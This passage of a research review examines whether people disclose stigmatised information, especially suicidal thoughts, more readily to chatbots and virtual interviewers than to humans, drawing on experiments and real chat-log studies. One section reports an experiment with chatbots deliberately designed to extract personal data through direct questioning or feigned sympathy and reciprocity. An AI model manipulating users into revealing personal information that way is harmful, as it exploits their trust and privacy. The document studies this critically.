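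Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. The researchers could have tested for it by analysing all participants in their assigned groups, whatever they ended up believing, but they do not report such an analysis. Even if the effect is real, including the doubters would probably have made it smaller. That smaller figure is more useful to a company, which cannot exclude users who doubt what it tells them.

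The experiment also had no live human interviewer. Participants in the human group talked to an animated character while a hidden stranger listened, which may be more unsettling than an ordinary conversation because the listener can see the participant without being seen. One participant complained about the people in the other room: "I don't even know these people." The result is therefore evidence that a hidden listener makes people more guarded, but it is not evidence that people tell a virtual interviewer more than they would tell a doctor. A July 2014 account from USC went too far when it said that people had been more honest about their symptoms and treated this as a reason for doctors to use virtual humans for screening.

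The experiment also cannot separate a dislike of human judgement from a dislike of being watched, because the instructions changed both at once. A third group, told that software ran the interview but that a person was watching, would have helped separate the two.

### Service members and symptoms of trauma

American service members who return from a deployment answer a health questionnaire that goes into their military record. Many fear that they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they report symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) compared answers to this questionnaire with answers to an anonymised version and to a virtual interviewer. Their study counted reported symptoms, which the 2014 conference paper did not.

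The first sample consisted of 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Technical failures removed five, leaving 24. All of them answered three questions in each of the three formats. The questions covered unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, and being constantly on guard. Two coders who did not know the details relevant to the hypothesis listened to the interviews, recorded each spoken answer as yes or no, and agreed every time.

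Participants reported an average of 0.79 symptoms to the virtual interviewer, 0.25 on the official form and 0.33 on the anonymised one. With 24 people answering three questions each, these averages correspond to about 19, 6 and 8 reports out of a possible 72. Both differences between the interviewer and the forms were statistically significant, though each amounts to only about a dozen reports.

Removing names from the form made almost no difference, which is surprising because in earlier research cited by Lucas and colleagues, service members who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as those who filled in the official form. That research compared volunteers with a larger group, whereas the Colorado study compared the same people's answers on both forms, but 24 people are too few to establish whether anonymity affects reporting.

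The forms and the interviewer also worded their questions differently. The forms asked whether an experience had been "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had caused symptoms in the past month. The interviewer asked participants to describe "any bad dreams" about their experiences, which is easier to agree to. For the second sample, the researchers therefore used the interviewer's exact words on the anonymised form. They recruited 132 serving and former members of the military, of whom 126 completed both assessments. This sample had no official form for comparison because many participants had left the service.

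With the wording matched, people reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference amounts to about 20 extra reports out of a possible 378. The interviewer raised the number of reported symptoms by 15% in this second sample, after more than doubling it in the first compared with the anonymised form.

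Lucas and colleagues found a stronger effect among the half of the sample with milder symptoms on a longer trauma questionnaire. Those people reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form, while the half with more severe symptoms reported 1.92 and 1.95. The researchers suggest that virtual interviewers could detect people ordinary screening misses.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. People who happen to score low on one form tend to score low on another the same day, but closer to the average on a different kind of measure. If everyone reported 0.16 more symptoms to the interviewer, and regression raised the low scorers by 0.2 and lowered the high scorers by 0.2, the low scorers would gain 0.36 symptoms and the high scorers would lose 0.04. The actual changes were a gain of 0.36 and a loss of 0.03. The interviewer may therefore have increased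 reporting equally in both halves.

In both samples, participants completed the anonymised form before the interview, which may have reminded them of symptoms they then mentioned aloud. People may also disclose more when asked to describe an experience than when ticking a box, whether or not a virtual interviewer is asking. Lucas and colleagues attribute the extra reports to rapport, but acknowledge that open questions on paper might have had some of the same effect. They also did not check the reports against a clinical diagnosis, so the study cannot show which format was more accurate.

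### Comparisons with a human interviewer

Pickard and Roster (2020) included the live interviewer that the Southern California experiment lacked. They randomly assigned 158 university students to answer sensitive open-ended questions from a recorded voice, a human-like virtual character or a person. Trained judges scored how much each student disclosed, and the students also rated their own disclosure.

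Students disclosed most to the recorded voice, which had no face. Replacing the human interviewer with a human-looking virtual character did not significantly change how much they disclosed. Pickard and Roster conclude that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure. However, the recorded voice may also have been less responsive than the other two interviewers, and students may have talked more because nobody was reacting to them.

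This result also shows why how comfortable people say they feel is a poor measure of how much they disclose. Pickard and others reported in a 2016 study, cited by Lucas and colleagues, that people felt more comfortable disclosing to a virtual interviewer than to its human counterpart. In the later experiment, that kind of comfort did not lead to more disclosure.

Some researchers have found that people say more to a human than to a machine. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) analysed 606 recorded answers from three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. In a soundproof room, each participant answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant about everyday matters such as money, relationships, work and health. Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025) report in *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond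 Accordingly?* that people chose much the same themes whoever was asking. But Guy Laban, who has run several such experiments, says that people tend to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot when they first meet it.

That observation led to an experiment in which 22 adults chatted with two identical chatbots in random order. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). Participants wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. Their answers to D12 contained stronger emotional language, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

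The effect is in the opposite direction to the 2014 result, but the two experiments used different questions and measures. Warren-Smith's team asked about neutral personal topics and counted words. People may feel that they owe a person a fuller answer, and they have little to hide about work or hobbies. The 2014 questions covered psychological symptoms, and the main outcome was fear. Someone can write at length to Sam about a job and still prefer to tell D12 about a crime. Word counts measure how much effort people put into an answer, which is useful to a classifier that depends on detail, but they are weak evidence about whether people admit to stigmatised things.

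Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people disclose through an online chat platform to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. According to the summary in *Replika in the Metaverse*, participants gained as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits from disclosing to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person. The content mattered more than the partner, since disclosing feelings helped more than disclosing facts. People who find that confiding in a machine feels as worthwhile as confiding in a person may do it again, but the experiment did not follow participants to find out.

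Alsaad's experiment produced the least favourable result for machines. People who imagined a mental health consultation were most willing to disclose to a doctor in person and least willing to disclose to a chatbot. The study also measured disinhibition, meaning how free people expected to feel from restraint and judgement. If machines relieve people of the fear of judgement, the chatbot should have scored highest. It scored 4.44, against 4.52 for the doctor who typed and 4.76 for the doctor in person, though all these differences could be due to chance.

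However, these answers were hypothetical. Participants in the face-to-face group had to imagine the consultation, while the others saw a picture of a phone screen, and those in the face-to-face group may have imagined a kinder and more attentive doctor than they would usually meet. The gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor is also weak evidence of how people treat a human correspondent, because many participants apparently thought the doctor was a machine too. The confidence interval for that gap runs from 0.09 points in the chatbot's favour to 0.83 points in the doctor's.

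### Experiments with language models

SimSensei's lines came from a fixed library. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a reply to anything, so it resembles a human interviewer more closely. But much of the research on language-model interviewers has measured whether people like them.

In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI system telephone 104 members of an American survey panel. When a human interviewer called back, most respondents said they had been at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. But only 24 people took part in the second round of follow-up calls, and the researchers called back only people who had answered at least one of the AI's questions. Of the 70 people who picked up the AI's call in that round, 29 hung up during the introduction, in which the system said it was an AI. The follow-up calls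 therefore probably missed some of the people least comfortable with the AI.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had a language model interview 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or text. People may well hide unpopular opinions on this subject, but the study focused on what the interviews could reveal about people's reasoning and on how participants rated the experience. Those who finished the interview rated it at least as highly as a standard survey. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults how willing they would be to share medical information with a chatbot in imagined situations, such as having anaemia or an eating disorder. Willingness depended more on the benefits and risks people saw in chatbots than on the type of illness. The scenarios included no human alternative, so the answers cannot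 show whether people would tell a chatbot more than a doctor.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment to measure what people typed to a language model. It tested how much personal data a chatbot could extract if its makers designed it to do so. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four styles of conversation. The first style was ordinary conversation, and the second was to ask openly for personal information. The third was to give useful help before asking, and the fourth, called reciprocal, added sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and learned the experiment's full purpose only afterwards.

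A program then counted the items of personal information in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with a human coder's. People told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing but told the three inquisitive ones much more, with over 90% of the people who talked to those disclosing something. Zhan and colleagues also tried an optional form that promised a more personalised conversation in return for personal details, and only 24% of people disclosed anything on it.

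That comparison is less favourable to chatbots than it looks. People could ignore the form once and move on, but the chatbots kept asking. Nearly everyone answered the paper and computer forms in the survey experiments, so the 24% mostly reflects how easy this form was to skip. The information was also mild. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often gave details of their health or income.

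The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the inquisitive ones is more informative. All were machines that could hold a conversation, but how much people disclosed depended heavily on whether the chatbot asked. Two services whose users are equally willing to answer could therefore record very different numbers of users with suicidal thoughts, because one chatbot asks how the user is feeling and the other does not.

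These three experiments leave out the most relevant comparison, which is whether someone with a stigmatised problem is more likely to admit it to a language model than to a person who asks the same question. Leybzon's and Wuttke's teams interviewed people but did not measure their candour. Zhan's team measured disclosure but had no human interviewer.

### Warmth

Zhan's experiment compared a warm, reciprocal chatbot with a direct one. People gave the reciprocal chatbot fewer items of personal information, but they saw less risk in talking to it and said they had given it less false information.

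The researchers checked some of these claims against what participants had told the recruitment company about their age, sex, country and work. They confirmed that 40 participants had given false information. Of these, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the one that offered help first, 4 to the reciprocal one and 3 to the ordinary one. Part of the difference may be that people who disclosed less gave the researchers less to check, especially with the ordinary chatbot. Even so, the direct chatbot seems to have drawn out both more answers and more lies, so counting disclosures alone would have made it look like the more effective interviewer.

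Other evidence suggests that warmth can make people say more but also make them keener to please. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rhim and colleagues (2022) found people disclosed more to a more conversational survey chatbot but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. The two effects are compatible, since someone who feels at ease may talk for longer and still care what the listener thinks. Chiang and colleagues describe another experiment in which people wrote longer and more positive messages to an empathetic language model than to a neutral one. A longer message gives a classifier more text to work with, but more positive wording could make a person in distress look less unwell.

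A machine's manner can affect what people tell it even if they do not believe it cares about them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users, most of whom thought that AI could neither share their feelings nor care about them. They nevertheless described telling it highly sensitive things because it understood their situation in depth and gave useful help. The study only included people who had already experienced a chatbot as empathetic, so it cannot show how common this is. The interviews suggest that competent answers may encourage some of the disclosure that researchers usually attribute to warmth.

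Familiarity has had less consistent effects. Participants in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) talked over two sessions to a chatbot that presented itself either as a stranger who would forget them or as a companion who would remember them. The companion put people more at ease discussing emotional subjects if the first session had dealt only with facts, but it did not help in every case. The researchers measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed.

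### Faces

Giving a program a face can make people more guarded, although a still photograph made no difference in the web survey by Tourangeau's team. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes a study in which people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual cue, especially if it also had an introverted personality.

MedPath's *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information* reports a University of Auckland trial that compared a talking digital human, a text chatbot and an online questionnaire. The trial planned to recruit 160 adults aged 18 to 35. On questions about loneliness, people gave the most socially desirable answers to the digital human, followed by the chatbot and then the questionnaire. They were also more likely to refuse to answer a sensitive question from the digital human than from the chatbot. Some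 said they had felt judged by the digital human, but the researchers heard no such complaint about the other two formats.

The face reduced only some kinds of disclosure. People told the digital human more about a recent stressful event than they told the chatbot or the questionnaire, and they described happy events more fully to it than in the questionnaire. When asked about sexual risk behaviour, they gave equally socially desirable answers in all three formats. A face may therefore make people less willing to admit a specific failing but more willing to describe an experience. This would help explain why Lucas and colleagues found that people reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer, which invited them to describe experiences, while Pickard and Roster found less disclosure to a virtual face than to a voice alone.

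Participants also rated the text chatbot as more human-like than the digital human. The digital human had raised their expectations and left some participants disappointed, and a few said they felt they were talking to no one. How human a program seems depends on more than its appearance, so researchers who vary only the face may not change how human it seems in the way they intend.

The effect of a face may also change with time. *It's only a computer* cites research by Vardoulakis in which patients who repeatedly used a health system with a virtual human gave increasingly flattering answers, while those who used a text-based system became more candid. The 2014 experiment involved a single session. If people begin to care what a character they meet every week thinks of them, a gain in candour at the first meeting could disappear.

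### Machines that disclose

When one person discloses something personal, the other tends to feel able or obliged to do the same. Moon (2000) tested whether this also happens with a computer that displayed only text. The computer offered some information about itself, such as a hardware limitation, before it asked a personal question. People disclosed more to a computer that did this, and they liked it better.

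It is odd that reciprocal self-disclosure works with a machine, since a machine has no private life to reveal. People may reciprocate out of habit, as Reeves and Nass would predict. The machine's remarks may also show people what kind of answer to give, as a sample answer on a form does.

Later researchers have had mixed results. Cao and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues found people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings, but *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes research in which even deep disclosures by a chatbot failed to create intimacy. More intimate disclosures do not always work better, perhaps because a chatbot's story about its own sadness is likely to strike some users as false, while a remark about slow hardware is true.

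Language models readily produce personal remarks. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, researchers scored the personal content of replies to intimate questions at 38.0 for AI and 32.3 for humans, although they scored only 12 sets of replies. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, but disclosure accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. The AI outperformed humans at establishing closeness only when the researchers labelled it as human. Closeness also differs from candour, since people sometimes hide the most from those whose good opinion they value.

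### The experiments compared

The table leaves out studies that measured only comfort or satisfaction. "Towards the machine" means people were more open with a machine, or with a partner they believed to be one.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It’s only a computer* | One virtual interviewer, with participants told that a computer or a human controlled it (145 analysed) | Less fear and impression management with the supposed computer | Towards the machine |
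| Lucas and colleagues, first sample | Virtual interviewer, official form and anonymised form (24 people) | 0.79, 0.25 and 0.33 symptoms | Towards the virtual interviewer |
| Lucas and colleagues, second sample | Virtual interviewer and anonymised form with the same wording (126 people) | 1.21 and 1.05 symptoms, p = 0.08 | Weakly towards the virtual interviewer |
| Pickard and Roster | Recorded voice, virtual character and live interviewer (158 students) | Most disclosure to the voice; no significant difference between the other two | Towards the machine only without a face |
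| MedPath (Auckland trial) | Digital human, text chatbot and questionnaire | More refusals with the face than with the chatbot, but a longer account of a stressful event | Mixed |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | Partner believed to be a chatbot or a person (98 people) | Equal benefits from disclosing | No difference |
| Dolan (Warren-Smith's experiment) | Identical chatbots introduced as a chatbot or a human (22 people) | More words to the supposed human | Towards the human |
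| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined doctor in person, typing doctor and chatbot (373 people) | Stated willingness of 4.78, 4.23 and 3.85 | Towards the doctor in person |
| Zhan and colleagues | Ordinary, direct, helpful and reciprocal chatbots (502 people) | Most items to chatbots that asked bluntly; fewer false details to the reciprocal one | No human comparison |
| Moon | Text-only computer with and without remarks about itself | More disclosure when the computer disclosed first | No human comparison |

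## What records of real chatbot use show

In the experiments, researchers chose the comparison and usually the questions. Records of real use show what people type when no researcher has asked them anything. However, these records contain only what people told the chatbot, not what they told a doctor the same week or kept from both.

### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

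| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% |
| Attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened levels) | 0.03% |

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* puts the number of weekly users that month at 800 million. The shares then come to about 1.2 million people for suicide, 560,000 for psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million for attachment. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the three figures would count them more than once. The headline is also imprecise, because the 0.15% excludes people who talk about suicide without mentioning a plan or intent, such as someone who writes only that she would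 be better off dead.

The shares of users are larger than the shares of messages because one message is enough to count a user for the whole week. Suppose 10,000 people send an average of 28 messages each in a week, or 280,000 in total. At OpenAI's rates, seven of these people and 28 of the messages would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, an average of four such messages for each of the seven. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because the message figure covers a wider range of signs than the user figure. Many of those messages may come from people with suicidal thoughts but no plan, whom the user figure leaves out.

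To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. The announcement doesn't give the number of conversations examined, the share that people checked, or the detector's error rates. Clinicians who graded the chatbot's replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but there is no equivalent figure for agreement about which users showed signs of risk.

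If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of ordinary users, those errors would equal two-thirds of the suicide estimate.

OpenAI later announced higher user numbers. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million users a week in February 2026, and *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gives 1.2 billion in October 2026, without stating whether that is a weekly figure. Applying the 0.15% share to 900 million users gives 1.35 million people, but this assumes the share stayed the same while the chatbot and its users changed.

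The figure for psychosis and mania also depends less on candour than the figure for suicide does. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft overhead are stealing their thoughts. Someone in that state may think they are reporting a fact about aircraft and have no sense of confessing to an illness. A rise in such messages would therefore be weak evidence that people had become more willing to disclose.

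### Other services

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using a program designed to protect users' privacy. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

One in 300 is 0.33%, more than twice OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent, but the two figures measure different things. Sharma and colleagues were studying how AI can weaken people's judgement, and they counted vulnerability because it makes this more likely, not to measure suicide risk. They also counted conversations, while OpenAI counted people. If a user has ten conversations in a week and mentions a suicide plan in one, OpenAI's method counts that user, while a count of conversations would include only one of the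 ten.

Estimates of emotional use vary partly because some count conversations and others count people. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people seek emotional support, advice or companionship. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure alongside surveys in which an estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes each week and 24% of American adults report having used chatbots for mental health. Someone who has thirty conversations about spreadsheets and one about a divorce adds very little to the share of emotional conversations, but can still be counted in a survey as a person who uses AI for emotional support.

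Emotional conversations are presumably much more common on services built for them, such as Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the company, examined 20,000 randomly chosen Ash sessions. Even there, clinicians who read 600 of the sessions without seeing the automated detector's results identified suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only six, or 1.0% (95% confidence interval about 0.4% to 2.2%).

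The Ash data also show that a change of method can look like a change in users. The number of flagged sessions fell from 576 of 10,000 in September 2025 to 224 of 10,000 in December, mostly because the researchers changed how they counted. They ran a language model four times on each session. In September they counted a session if any run flagged it, and in December only if at least three did. Under the December rule, the September count would have been 258, because 318 of the sessions were flagged in only one or two runs. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

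### Donated conversations

Companies rarely let outsiders search their logs, so some researchers ask users to donate their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had 300 people request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and share them. The histories contained 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, most of them written before the participants heard of the study. All 300 were fairly heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each.

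The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to label each turn, meaning one user message and its reply. The labels covered whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an advisor, an assistant or a companion, and whether the message contained personal data. Users revealed personal data in more than 35% of companion turns, compared with 18% to 20% of advisor and assistant turns.

This suggests that people tell a companion more about themselves, but personal data in the legal sense includes names, contact details and economic information, which need not be intimate. More than half of the conversations about job applications or drafting emails contained personal data. Roleplay made up 43.3% of companion use, so some of the "personal" details may belong to invented characters. Mental health made up another 24.3%, so part of the difference may come from the subject rather than the relationship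 with the companion.

The labels are also rough. In a sample that people checked, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a turn contained personal data 79% of the time. If 22% of turns contain personal data, as Karnam and colleagues estimate, a program that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time. The comparison between roles is more reliable than the exact percentages if GPT-4o made similar mistakes in each role.

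In 2023, between 60% and 70% of participants revealed some personal data, and the share later rose above 90%. Participants may have become more trusting, but heavier use could produce the same rise, because anyone who sends a single revealing message is counted as having disclosed. The share of each person's messages that contain personal data would better measure whether people are becoming more willing to disclose.

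In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. A language model sorted messages by whether they contained sensitive personal content, milder personal content or none, and it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. Another program then identified the topics. Among conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use.

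The 18.0% is the share with suicidal thoughts among conversations that the researchers had already selected for their sensitive content. If one in ten of all conversations had such content, and suicidal thoughts appeared only in those, they would appear in 1.8% of all conversations. If half had such content, the figure would be 9%.

A suicidal statement on a service like this may also belong to a fictional character, since romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions and dark or risky roleplay in 30.7%. Donors also chose which conversations to share and may have held back the most painful ones.

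In the survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots. This fits the possibility that some people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. However, the relationship was weak, and the survey measured willingness to disclose, not what people typed.

Moore's team collected chat logs from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot, and left out logs without evidence of delusions. The logs contained 391,562 messages. A language model flagged 81 as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 133 as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read the flagged messages and confirmed 69 of the 81 and 82 of the 133, so more than a third of the messages flagged as violent were false alarms. Moore's team reports that it took many revisions to make the model distinguish roleplay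 from sincere statements.

The share of messages about suicide is a poor guide to how much danger a person is in. The 69 confirmed messages are 0.018% of the total, lower than the 0.05% that OpenAI estimated for ordinary traffic, yet one of these users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The strict cut-off probably missed some relevant messages, and these users also wrote tens of thousands of messages about other things, such as scientific theories and whether the chatbot was conscious.

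### How disclosure develops within a conversation

It is hard to tell from long chat logs whether people open up gradually. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) explains that in natural conversations, the depth of disclosure changes along with the topic, the order of events and the length of the exchange. Someone who first mentions suicidal thoughts in the fortieth message may have come to trust the chatbot, the conversation may have turned to a recent divorce, or the person may have meant to mention the thoughts all along.

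Kwok and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the users. A language model played people with different fears and disclosed on a fixed schedule, at levels ranging from small talk to emotional vulnerability. This let the researchers send a chatbot messages of the same depth after different conversation histories. The chatbots replied differently depending on this history, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The effect depended mainly on how much deep disclosure had built up, and it often lasted for several turns after the conversation returned to lighter subjects.

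The experiment shows that a chatbot's manner can change as a user confides in it. A person's later disclosures may partly be a reaction to that change, whereas the last question on a form is worded the same way whatever the earlier answers were. The experiment can't show how candid users are, because no real people took part.

### Which figures are comparable

The table brings together the rates that concern suicide or severe distress.

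| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages with any indicator of suicidal thoughts or intent | ChatGPT messages | 0.05% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with a severely vulnerable user | Claude conversations | about 0.33% |
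| Stamatis and colleagues | Sessions with suicidal or self-harm content, confirmed by clinicians | Random sample of Ash sessions | 1.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversations about suicidal thoughts | Highly disclosing Character.AI conversations | 18.0% |
| Moore and colleagues | Messages with thoughts of suicide or self-harm, confirmed by hand | Messages in the logs of 19 harmed users | 0.018% |

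The highest share is a thousand times the lowest, mostly because the researchers counted different things and divided by different totals. The figures for Claude and Ash are the most comparable, since each describes ordinary conversations on a single service. But the Claude figure covers severe vulnerability, while the Ash figure covers suicidal or self-harm content, and people go to Ash for help with their mental health.

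### How severe the disclosures are

Clinicians often grade suicidal thoughts with the Columbia scale, which runs from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent to act. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) adapts the scale to chatbot conversations. A wish to fall asleep and never wake up counts as passive, thinking about killing oneself as active, and being ready to do it today as intent. The study used scripted messages, so it doesn't show how often real users make each kind of disclosure.

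Records of real use are not much more informative on this point. OpenAI's figure for users covers only planning and intent, while its figure for messages combines everything from implicit signs of suicidal thoughts upwards. Zhang's team used a single category for suicidal thoughts. Moore's team and Stamatis's team each combined suicidal thoughts with self-harm, which people often do without wanting to die. Researchers therefore can't work out from these figures how many people express passive thoughts for each person who describes a plan. A service that reviews only plans can't estimate how many milder disclosures it is leaving to the chatbot.

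Some of the most serious disclosures may be the hardest to recognise. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who devised a code of shapes and colours, in which black meant thinking intensely about it and red meant being about to do it. When the user later used only the symbols, the app's safety classifier did not react. The user had told the chatbot how severe things were more precisely than most people tell a doctor, but only someone who had read the earlier explanation could understand it.

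Even less is known about whether people are disclosing something for the first time. None of these log studies reports how many users had already told someone else. Some probably had told no one, since many participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues turned to AI to avoid burdening other people.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She did tell her parents about anxiety and poor sleep in the autumn of 2024, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". Her parents knew she was unwell, but only the chatbot had the information that would have shown them how serious it was.

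The case shows that people can tell a chatbot things they keep from everyone else, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It became public after she died. People who confide only in a chatbot and later recover are much less likely to appear in the news, as are people who tell both a chatbot and a therapist.

### Why population surveys cannot supply a disclosure rate

In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, an annual American government survey, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% report having made a plan, which is the closer match to OpenAI's category. If the true share with a plan is 1.5%, dividing OpenAI's 0.15% by it gives 10%, which might seem to be the proportion of people with a plan who tell ChatGPT about it.

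That figure doesn't mean that, mainly because the survey covers a year and OpenAI's estimate covers a week. Comparing them requires knowing how many weeks of the year a typical person with a plan has it in mind. The table shows how much the comparison depends on that number, assuming that 1.5% of people have a plan at some point in the year.

| Weeks per year with a plan | Share of people with a plan in a given week | Apparent disclosure rate (0.15% divided by that share) |
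|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 520% |
| 5 | 0.14% | 104% |
| 10 | 0.29% | 52% |
| 26 | 0.75% | 20% |
| 52 | 1.50% | 10% |

A rate above 100% is impossible, so if plans usually last only about a week, at least one of the other assumptions must be wrong. But the survey doesn't show how long plans last, so every row from 10% to 100% remains possible even if the other assumptions are right.

The weekly figure can't be reliably converted into a yearly one, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the users it counts one week reappear the next. The yearly figure could range from 0.15% of users, if they were the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people every week. The higher figure exceeds the share of American adults who report having seriously considered suicide at all.

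The two populations also differ. ChatGPT has users all over the world, including teenagers, while the survey covers American adults. Some people may open ChatGPT because they are in distress, which would make users active in a given week more likely to be suicidal than the general population. Others may be too unwell to use it. Without knowing how many of ChatGPT's users are suicidal, one can't tell whether a high count means they are unusually candid or unusually likely to be in danger.

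Some people who write to a chatbot about a suicide plan don't have one themselves. A novelist may be drafting a scene, and a mother may paste in a message from her son and ask what she should do. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it handled such conversations in its estimates, and it doesn't give the error rates needed to correct the count for missed cases and false alarms.

The survey figure also depends on whether respondents disclose their thoughts. Many of the adolescents described earlier reported suicidal thoughts when prompted but denied them on a later survey. If adults do the same, more people have suicidal thoughts than the survey indicates. The weekly count depends on both how many users are in danger and how many of them say so, and a survey of other people over another period can't show how much each contributes.

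### A study that could isolate candour

To separate them, researchers would need to measure people's suicidal thoughts independently of what they type to a chatbot. They could recruit regular users and send them short, confidential questions several times a day for a month, as in the adolescent study. Each evening, participants would also record whom they had told about any suicidal thoughts. At the end of the month, the researchers would ask participants to donate their chatbot conversations. Clinicians who had not seen the participants' other answers would then rate what each person had disclosed to the chatbot and how serious it was.

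Suppose 200 participants report suicidal thoughts during the month. If 60 of them told the chatbot and 40 told a professional, including 20 who told both, the disclosure rates would be 30% for the chatbot and 20% for professionals. Forty people would have told the chatbot but no professional. The researchers could then check whether those 40 had milder thoughts than the others, which can't be checked with existing logs.

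If researchers asked for the conversations only at the end of the study, participants would be less likely to censor what they typed. Some would refuse to donate them, but their daily answers would show whether they had been more suicidal than those who agreed. The daily questions might lead people to think about suicide more, or to mention it to the chatbot. Researchers would also have to tell participants what they would do if someone reported a suicide plan, and some participants might hide one for that reason. The study would still miss people who conceal their suicidal thoughts in both their daily answers and their chats.

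The study would need a large sample. If 1% of users have suicidal thoughts in a given week, 10,000 participants would include only about 100 of them. Recruiting people who have recently been suicidal would produce more cases, but these people may already have told a doctor, and those who have told nobody would be the hardest to find.

Even then, a higher rate for the chatbot might mean that people confided in it because it was available at night, rather than because it was a machine. To test this, researchers could randomly assign participants to receive the same written question about suicidal thoughts, at the same hour, from either a chatbot or a nurse. Among participants who had reported such thoughts in the daily questions, they could then compare how many disclosed them to the chatbot and how many to the nurse.

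## How greater candour changes base rates and the meaning of a disclosure

The share of users who truthfully disclose a condition equals its prevalence multiplied by their disclosure propensity. Suppose that 10,000 of a service's million users have suicidal thoughts in a given month and a fifth of them tell the chatbot. The true-disclosure rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 2,000 people. The company counts flags, though, and its detector misses some disclosures and flags some people who made none:

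flag rate = (true-disclosure rate × sensitivity) + (share with no true disclosure × false-alarm rate)

If the detector catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 1,800 people correctly and 998 by mistake, or 2,798 in total.

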